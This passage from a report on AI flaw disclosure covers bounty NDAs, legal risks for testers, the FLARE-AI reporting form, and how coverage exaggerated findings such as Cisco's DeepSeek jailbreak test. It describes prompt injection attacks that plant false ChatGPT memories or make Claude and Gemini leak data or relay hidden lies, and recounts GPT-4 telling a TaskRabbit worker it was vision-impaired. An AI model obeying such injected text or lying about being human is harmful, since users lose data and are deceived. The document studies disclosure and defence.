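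Coordinated disclosure traditionally set an agreed delay of a few months, which gave the company a deadline. A permanent NDA removes that deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that legal scholars have documented the same change in software bounties, so AI developers did not invent the practice. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

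Some skilled testers may refuse to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, where one user called the OpenAI bounty a good match for their interests but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many capable testers stay away. Those who do can still post their jailbreaks on X, because they haven't signed an NDA.

Keeping one jailbreak secret also achieves less if others are easy to find. One of the two authors took part in research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An attacker who never learns of Marek's framing could presumably find another way to jailbreak a model like those two.

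Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then. A general description might still give an attacker a hint, so somebody would have to check the wording. But the risk and extra work seem small compared with the benefit of letting outsiders see how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them.

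### What the researcher risks

Marek also has to consider that the company can close his account, since asking a chatbot for advice on misusing medicines probably breaks its terms of use, whatever his reasons. Losing the account would be a nuisance for Marek, but it could end the work of someone who studies the model for a living. Terms of use may also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Bugcrowd repeats a plausible warning from Longpre and Appel that broad readings of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

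Lawsuits and prosecutions are a more serious possibility. Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punish unauthorised access, and a company could argue that testing that breaks its terms is unauthorised. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office has made exemptions for security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. Someone who only types questions into a public chatbot probably faces less risk under these laws than someone who probes the servers behind it.

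Companies' policies rarely make the legal position clearer. Among the policies in Piao and colleagues' sample that don't mention AI, only 9% named a specific law. In others, companies asked researchers to obey "all applicable laws and regulations", which is little help to someone without a lawyer.

A safe harbour is meant to remove some of this risk. Anthropic, for example, promises in its bounty policy not to take legal action over research that follows the policy. The researcher must act in good faith, do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, make no threats and obey the law. Anthropic alone decides ("in our sole determination") whether the researcher has met these conditions. The promise does not mention account bans, and no company can promise that a prosecutor or another company won't take legal action.

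The promise may not cover jailbreaking at all. Anthropic promises to protect research that follows its policy, but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. The older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", but welcomes reports of jailbreaks a few lines later. A cautious lawyer might tell Marek that Anthropic would like his report but has not clearly promised to protect him for the testing behind it.

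Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of policies that mention AI and in 18% of other policies. Across the whole sample, that works out at about 54 companies, or one in five.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists three main obstacles to outside testing: a lack of legal protection, a weak culture of reporting and too few places to report. Longpre and Appel summarised the group's proposals in March 2025. Evaluators would follow a checklist for good-faith testing and responsible reporting. Developers would protect evaluators who did so, and would offer "flaw bounties" that pay for more than security bugs. The group also proposed a central body to pass reports on to every company affected.

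### What the law requires of developers

Developers are still mostly free to decide which reports they accept, but new laws are beginning to limit that freedom. Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 for manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, these manufacturers need a channel for outside reports and the ability to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. The duty to notify covers severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A company could argue, as DeepSeek did to CERT/CC, that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability.

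The EU's AI Act also provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It also requires the office to give the public a way to report them. Most of these incidents involve actual harm or a loss of control over a model, so Marek's twenty conversations would not qualify. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to accept a jailbreak report from a member of the public.

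### Getting one report to every company affected

Marek knows his framing works on two assistants, but he hasn't tried it on ten others, and developers seem to rarely pass reports on. Anthropic tells researchers they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations and that it will never try to restrict this. But in the same policy, it asks them not to reveal a flaw in its own systems to any third party until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. Marek could tell the rival about its flaw at once, but he would have to leave out that Claude has it too.

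An outsider who wants several organisations to know about a flaw would have to report it to each of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms. All three are among the lead authors behind FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form meant to reduce this work.

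The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to developers (one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI) and accepted reports only about the developer's own products. The other eight, run by bodies such as CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, took reports about any company. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Eight of the 12 had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the team found no common machine-readable format for sharing them. Only two forms had a field for whether the flaw was already public, although staff who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

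Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. People who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted a detailed one. Most of the organisations were North American or European, so the form may suit other regions less well.

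The finished form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process ends and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime. Of the 12 older systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

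Marek would answer no, yes and no. The first two answers determine which of four types a report belongs to. His would presumably be a vulnerability report, since he has found a weakness that others could misuse but knows of no harm so far. The form accepts all four types, so the type affects only which questions come next and where the report might go.

He then names the assistants and describes what happened. He must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30, for example to explain how to reproduce the flaw or say whether he plans to publish. The website shows him the usage policies for those products so that he can point to the rule the assistant broke. At the end he can download the report as a file that other organisations' software can read, and choose from a list of suggested recipients. The site does not store reports by default, so a thief would not find a central collection of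 working jailbreaks there.

An outsider can report a flaw to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's specialists and the university's AI security incident team review it and, if they think it worthwhile, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a note about the flaw or, in some cases, give it a CVE number. The specialists could make up for Marek's narrow testing by checking whether other products share the weakness. But CERT/CC can't make anyone answer, as the missing statements in its 2025 jailbreak note show.

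Longpre and colleagues describe a system in which a reporter can send one report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But in the launch announcement on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations". They didn't say how many or which ones, though the university's account identifies VINCE as one of them. For other recipients, the site produced only a mailing list and a file for the reporter to send. Marek would save time by writing one report instead of several, but he might still have to send most of the copies himself.

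There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. The team tested whether people could use the form but left its effect on reporting rates and coordination for later research. In the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence thought the system could be useful but expected a flood of reports, many of them not serious. A form that is easier to use could well add to that flood. Security researchers the team consulted shared this concern and suggested software that recognises near-identical reports.

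### Sharing between developers and an independent clearinghouse

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike a public form, the agreement lets firms exchange working jailbreaks and the data needed to train defences without exposing either to the public. But Marek can't file a report there, and a company outside the agreement may hear nothing. Outsiders also can't tell how much the members share, which makes it hard to say whether the agreement solves the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it.

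Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer that an independent clearinghouse manage the whole process. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the flaw. After that, it would pay the finder a bounty, help them publish, and release figures on how long each model's fixes took.

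A clearinghouse that grades flaw reports would go further than the coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed, which would mainly route reports, and FLARE-AI, which leaves the judging to whoever receives the report. A trial at the 2024 DEF CON conference gives some reason to think that outsiders could do the grading. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants submitted flaw reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. But grading reports at one event is much easier than grading jailbreaks involving biological weapons all year, and the clearinghouse would need scarce specialists.

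The body would also hold a collection of dangerous jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the developers to pay for the bounties, and depending on their money might make the body hesitate to publish embarrassing figures about them. Government funding would avoid that problem. In June 2026, three members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of the flaws. Knight reported that members of the FLARE-AI team advised on the bill.

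## How does coverage make findings look bigger than they are?

Most people who hear about a flaw in an AI model read a news story or summary rather than the tester's own report, and that account may lack details that would help them judge the finding. Sometimes a reporter dropped those details, but in some of the best-known cases the tester or the developer had already left them out.

### DeepSeek's 100%

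At the end of January 2025, when DeepSeek's new R1 model was getting heavy news coverage, Cisco published a security test of it. Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, ran the test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request, and on R1 it succeeded all 50 times. Cisco ran the same test on five other models and showed the results in a chart.

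| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% |

Cisco's summary left out these other rates. It said that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". This is fair for o1-preview, but Llama blocked only two requests.

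Much of the coverage made the same contrast. Dyos's *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (2025) compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model that did best. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* added only Claude, which came second. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gave Llama's 96% attack success rate, but only near the end. CX Today was one of the few outlets to point out that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

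Some articles also got the figures wrong. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* credited GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name looks like a blend of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made a more serious mistake. It reported attack success rates as blocking rates, stating that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and Gemini 64%, when they actually blocked 14% and 36%. The article then recommended that the US government ban DeepSeek. It also cited other reasons, such as DeepSeek's handling of personal data, but with the correct figures, Cisco's test would count against GPT-4o almost as much as against DeepSeek.

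### What 50 requests can show

A result of 50 out of 50 is consistent with any true success rate from about 93% to 100%. If the program could jailbreak R1 on a share *p* of all HarmBench requests, it would succeed on all 50 randomly chosen requests with probability *p*⁵⁰. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any rate that would produce such a high result less than 2.5% of the time, and solving *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.93.

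By the same kind of arithmetic, R1 and Llama may have been equally weak. Assuming they faced the same 50 requests, they differed on only two, and Llama did better on both. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, that would happen a quarter of the time, as often as two coins both land heads. GPT-4o did better than R1 on seven requests and worse on none. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so R1 was probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o on this test.

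The 93% applies only to requests like those in HarmBench, attacked with Cisco's program. R1's results vary widely between collections of requests. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed R1's scores on Stanford University's safety benchmarks, where the best possible score is 1. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests. Stanford's method differs from Cisco's, so the 0.47 does not contradict Cisco's result. But a reporter who saw only the 0.98 could have written that R1 passes nearly every safety test.

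DeepSeek's safeguards do seem weak. In 2026 FAR.AI tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to its *Security Stress Test*, attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. The coverage of R1 was therefore right about DeepSeek and misled readers mainly about its competitors.

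### How many times did they try?

Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if its program found any jailbreak that worked, and did not say how many the program tried. Dyos called the 50 requests "jailbreak" prompts, so a reader could easily think Cisco had made 50 attempts and succeeded every time.

As with prompt injection, a jailbreak's success rate depends on the number of tries. If it works on 1% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so both figures can describe the same model.

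Researchers can also confuse how often an attack works on a single try with how often it works at least once in many tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study of two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2. The study reported that the new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, whereas the older method searched for a good wording and then got a single answer. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

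The new method varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers to each request at each of 49 settings. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

An invented example shows how both can be true. At a low temperature, a model might always comply with 20 requests out of 100 and always refuse the other 80. A single try then succeeds 20% of the time, and asking 49 times makes no difference. At a high temperature, the model might comply with each request 20% of the time. The success rate for a single try is the same, but almost every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

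Chouldechova and colleagues also tested requests without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests from another study to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two teams judged success with different software, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, researchers who announce a new jailbreak should probably show that it works better than sending the same plain request 50 times.

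The single-try rate is relevant to an ordinary user who asks once. For a determined attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a good answer, the chance of at least one success is more relevant. If a news story gives a rate without the number of tries, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

Cisco's own researchers now warn against relying on a single rate. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. Combining the two tests ranked the models differently than either did alone, so running only one may mislead people about which model is safer.

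Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, so reporting only success or failure would make all the models look the same. The team therefore records how long each jailbreak took, although Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric".

### What counts as a success?

Cisco reported that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request. But a model can agree to help and then give vague, incomplete or wrong instructions. Cisco had both people and software verify the jailbreaks, but did not say whether anyone checked that the answers would work.

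Marek, the pharmacist, could check his fourteen successes. If the assistant got the pharmacology wrong in five of them, the safeguard would have failed fourteen times, but only nine answers would help someone misuse a medicine. He should report both numbers, because wrong advice about medicines can also hurt people, whereas wrong instructions for building a weapon are more likely to be useless.

Testers who have thousands of answers to judge often use software, which makes mistakes. Suppose the software recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the software judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. On one model, it recognises 76% of successes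 and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so it reports a rate of 46%. On the other, those shares are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model looks clearly less safe, although both have the same true rate.

Automated judges sometimes label harmless responses as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often made this mistake with one of Claude 2.1's safe responses, but rarely with other models. In another study, the judge counted some answers as successful attacks although they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. The researchers spotted the problem and removed those answers.

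Sometimes the request is harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were all supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. The original study had also reported that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly allowed in two. A jailbreak that got a model to answer all ten would have a 100% success rate, even though OpenAI arguably permits most of those answers.

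### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In August 2025 ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. While running, the program used an OpenAI model, which anyone can download, to write its attack scripts. ESET had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

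ESET wrote in the same announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack. It thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished work, and noted that a function for destroying data did not seem to be built yet. But these caveats came below a headline about a discovery. ESET's press release put the words "proof of concept" in the last of five bullet points, in a sentence that ended by calling the threat "very real".

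Some reporters claimed more than ESET had. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* attributed the program to "hackers". Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had found it "in the wild", meaning in use against real victims, although ESET had said the opposite.

PromptLock turned out to be the work of Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and his colleagues, who had built it to study whether a language model could run a whole ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without marking it as academic work, and it did not function outside the laboratory. On 3 September, a week after its press release, ESET added a note to its announcement saying the news supported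 its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET kept its claim to have found the first AI-powered ransomware.

The correction was also somewhat exaggerated. iTnews reported that ESET had judged the files to be working ransomware by malicious actors, although ESET had called them a probable proof of concept from the start. NYU's engineering school, Tandon, wrote in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET had learned only later that PromptLock "was not actual malware". Raz said the episode showed that such systems could "deceive security experts". ESET's experts had been largely right about what the program was, though they had not known who wrote it.

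Other records are accurate. The OECD's entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) describes the prototype, PromptLock, as having caused no harm. Infosecurity Magazine added a correction to its story. The same article covered a report of real crimes, including one by a criminal who had used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware. That case had actual victims, but PromptLock had a name and could be called the first of its kind.

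### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a short account of a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and OpenAI's account ended with the worker providing the results.

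The story became famous. Vice credited GPT-4 with hiring the worker in its headline, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. But it also warned that some details were unclear, and reported the centre's conclusion that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources. TechCentral wrote that the bot had thought of lying to a human "all by itself".

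The centre's testing team, now an independent organisation called METR, later published the full record in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. It shows how much help GPT-4 had:

- The researchers' instructions told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it.
- GPT-4 had no working web browser. It wrote commands such as "click on Chat", and a researcher carried them out and typed back what was on the screen.
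- The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher deleted this plan and wrote a new one, which pointed out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.
- The worker solved that puzzle and then a second one, but the second answer came too late. The CAPTCHA had expired and the researcher ended the test, so GPT-4 never logged in.

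GPT-4 did, however, come up with the lie without any researcher suggesting it. The model wrote beforehand that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. TechCentral was therefore right about the lie, although the researchers had already given GPT-4 a false name to use. But the record contradicts the wider impression that GPT-4 had found, hired and paid a worker on its own initiative and got past the CAPTCHA.

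It is hard to blame reporters for this, because OpenAI's account mentioned neither the researcher at the browser nor the expired CAPTCHA. The centre had allowed the researcher's help so that it could explore abilities slightly beyond what the model could do alone. ARC Evals said the example had received "more attention than we anticipated", and it linked to the full record when it announced its first public report. In the tests for that report, agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help.

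The story kept spreading without the correction. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* leaves out the help GPT-4 got from researchers. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay on Substack, quotes a later retelling that calls GPT-4's ability to hire a human "maybe most frightening" of all. The researchers had given GPT-4 a debit card, which answers the essayist's sensible question about how a program that can't get past a CAPTCHA could pay somebody online.

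### Alarming headlines and actual attacks

Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, tried in August 2026 to find out how much of the "AI hype in the news" reflected real danger. It examined more than 1,250 CVE-listed vulnerabilities in AI products from 50 vendors and found evidence that 4.2% of them, or roughly 53, had been exploited.

Expel is a security vendor that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if most flaws turn out not to matter. Its definition of evidence is also loose, because it includes demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited and scores that predict whether attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. Neither shows that anyone has exploited it. The share would be lower under a stricter definition, but nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed, so the true share could be higher.

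There are further reasons to doubt Expel's figures. Expel looked more closely at ten AI tools and listed the top three vulnerabilities for nine of them and the top six for the tenth. For every tool, the number of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation matches the number listed, so Expel may have counted only the ones it chose to list. Some totals are also inconsistent. For example, LangChain's is 82 in one place and 55 in another.

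Even if the 4.2% is correct, it is a share of known flaws, not the "actual AI exploitation risk" that Expel calls it. That share doesn't measure damage, and a single exploited flaw in a popular tool can do a lot. Most of the flaws Expel describes are ordinary software bugs in tools built around models, so the figure is also weak evidence of how often people use jailbreaks to do harm. Expel's figures suggest that a new AI vulnerability usually doesn't mean an attack is under way, but they can't show how much the news exaggerates, because Expel didn't collect or count any headlines.

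### Where the exaggeration starts

Health researchers have measured this kind of exaggeration much more carefully. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the scientific papers they described and with the 668 news stories that resulted. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for example by saying that wine causes cancer when the paper found only that wine drinkers get cancer more often.

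Between 33% and 40% of the releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the release did. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated in each case.

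| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release accurate | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice did not replicate in the second study. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because of their definition of exaggeration, which would have included a journalist sensibly adding a warning not to eat too much chocolate. The other two results were very similar in both studies. They don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and journalists might exaggerate an exciting finding independently. But many journalists work from press releases under time pressure, so it seems likely that much of the exaggeration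 passed from the releases into the news.

Exaggerating may not have brought the universities more coverage. In 2011, newspapers and other outlets picked up 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The repeat study found no clear benefit either, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats put journalists off. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer overstated causal claims in later releases, so universities may have learned from the earlier studies.

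The AI cases fit this pattern only partly. Cisco contrasted R1 starkly with its competitors before any reporter did, and OpenAI left the researchers' help out of the TaskRabbit story. But other writers described PromptLock as "in the wild" and reported GPT-4o's failures as successes.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI security news, so it is unknown how often stories exaggerate or who usually starts the exaggeration. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), one of the two closest studies, compares how much attention news outlets in different countries and with different political leanings give to each type of AI risk, but leaves how they describe those risks to future research. The other, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), looks at which harms the news covers, not whether the stories are accurate.

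A count like Sumner's would be harder for AI. The health researchers could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but a security vendor's blog post is often both the study and the advertisement for it. Anyone checking the coverage would need the prompts, the model's answers and the number of attempts, and vendors often don't publish them.

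## How do companies play findings down or leave them unanswered?

Unlike security vendors, who usually gain if a flaw looks serious, developers usually gain if it looks minor. But they seldom dispute the facts in a report. More often they don't reply, or they say that their programme doesn't cover the flaw or that the product is working as expected. Some fix the flaw without telling customers, and others don't act on a warning until people get hurt.

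### No answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's email address for reporting problems with its models, with screenshots of several very harmful answers. One screenshot, partly blacked out, showed step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI sent only an automated response.

Staff at xAI may still have read the message and fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper doesn't say whether the jailbreak kept working, and xAI doesn't seem to have given its own account. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing back can't tell whether it is safe to publish, or whether the message reached anyone who understood it.

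Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a similar complaint in *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025). They started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models were still vulnerable to it. They developed a broader version that worked on nearly every model they tested, then contacted several companies directly and through bounty programmes. They wrote that several never responded, while others said their bounties didn't cover such flaws and suggested different channels. But according to Hayadan's *Dark language models*, a news report on the research, only one major company failed to respond.

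Fire and colleagues don't name the companies, quote their replies or say when they wrote to them, so nobody can tell which version is right, and no company has a specific accusation to answer. Being sent to another channel is also a minor complaint if that channel works.

A better-documented case comes from *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). The research team emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received "no meaningful feedback". They then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they found on published papers, and one answered. They also contacted OpenAI through a form on 20 May. OpenAI thanked them and said it had passed the findings to the responsible teams, but that reply doesn't show that it did more about the flaw than Anthropic did.

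Personal contacts seem to help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which Marek, the pharmacist, couldn't do. But some of this is an old problem. Piao and colleagues cite research in which people who report ordinary software bugs also complain of slow replies, limited feedback and arguments over severity.

### Ruled out of scope

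OpenAI and Anthropic each closed a report from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, saying the flaw was a model safety issue, not a security issue. Both later fixed or accepted what he had found, but apparently for different reasons.

In May 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that a website could use prompt injection to plant false memories in ChatGPT that would carry over into later conversations. OpenAI closed the report as a safety issue, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In June he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed and every answer to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September.

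OpenAI made that fix before he published, so publication can't have prompted it, although OpenAI may have expected him to publish eventually. The stronger demonstration is a better explanation. OpenAI also largely kept to its original view. It blocked the route by which data left the app, but a website could still plant memories.

Rehberger had already reported this route in April 2023, and OpenAI's partial fix that December protected only the web version. He warned about the gap at the time, but OpenAI then released Mac and Android apps with the same weakness.

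Rehberger had to build working spyware before OpenAI treated planted memories as part of a security problem. Companies can reasonably ask for proof that a flaw has consequences, but someone with less skill or time would have stopped after the first refusal, and OpenAI might have learned of the leak from an attacker.

On 25 October 2025 Rehberger reported that malicious instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's private data, including past conversations, to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Rehberger objected on his blog: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. In an update, Rehberger put the error down to a "process hiccup".

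SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic changed its mind after he had published. Publication probably changed the answer, since only five days had passed and he doesn't mention sending any new evidence. Anthropic's explanation is also believable, because whoever closed the report within an hour may have seen that it involved a prompt injection and looked no further. Still, the flaw clearly met the ordinary definition of a vulnerability, because it let an outsider read a user's private data.

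Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. The warning was honest, but the advice only works if a user notices the leak while it is happening.

The new answer didn't close the route in every product. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how the firm Prompt Armor had used the same route to take files from Cowork, a newer Anthropic product. In July, Willison (2026) wrote about another leak, through which researchers obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. This is quite possible, since in-house testers look for the same things, but the finder can't verify it. Anthropic could settle such disputes by showing the bounty platform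 a dated internal record.

### Called expected behaviour

Some characters don't appear on a screen, but a model may still read them, so an attacker can use them to send an AI assistant text that its user can't see. In September 2025 FireTail, a security vendor, told Google that Gemini had this weakness.

In one test, FireTail hid text in calendar invitations. According to vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the text made Gemini give the user a false organiser, description and meeting link, while the calendar itself showed an ordinary title. This worked even if the user hadn't accepted the invitation.

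Cyber Security News reported that FireTail disclosed the flaw to Google on 18 September and received a "no action" response. Google's reasons, quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, were that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

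Google has a point, since anybody can already put a lie in a calendar invitation, but hidden text makes the lie harder to detect. A suspicious user can read an ordinary invitation and check who sent it, whereas a user hears the hidden lie from an assistant that is supposed to be summarising the calendar, and sees nothing wrong on the screen.

Other developers also seem to have thought the problem worth fixing. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested a related technique that hides instructions behind an emoji. The table combines those results with those from 2025.

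| Product | Invisible characters, 2025 | Instructions behind an emoji, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Resisted |
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Copilot | Resisted | Not listed |
| Meta's assistant | Not listed | Resisted |

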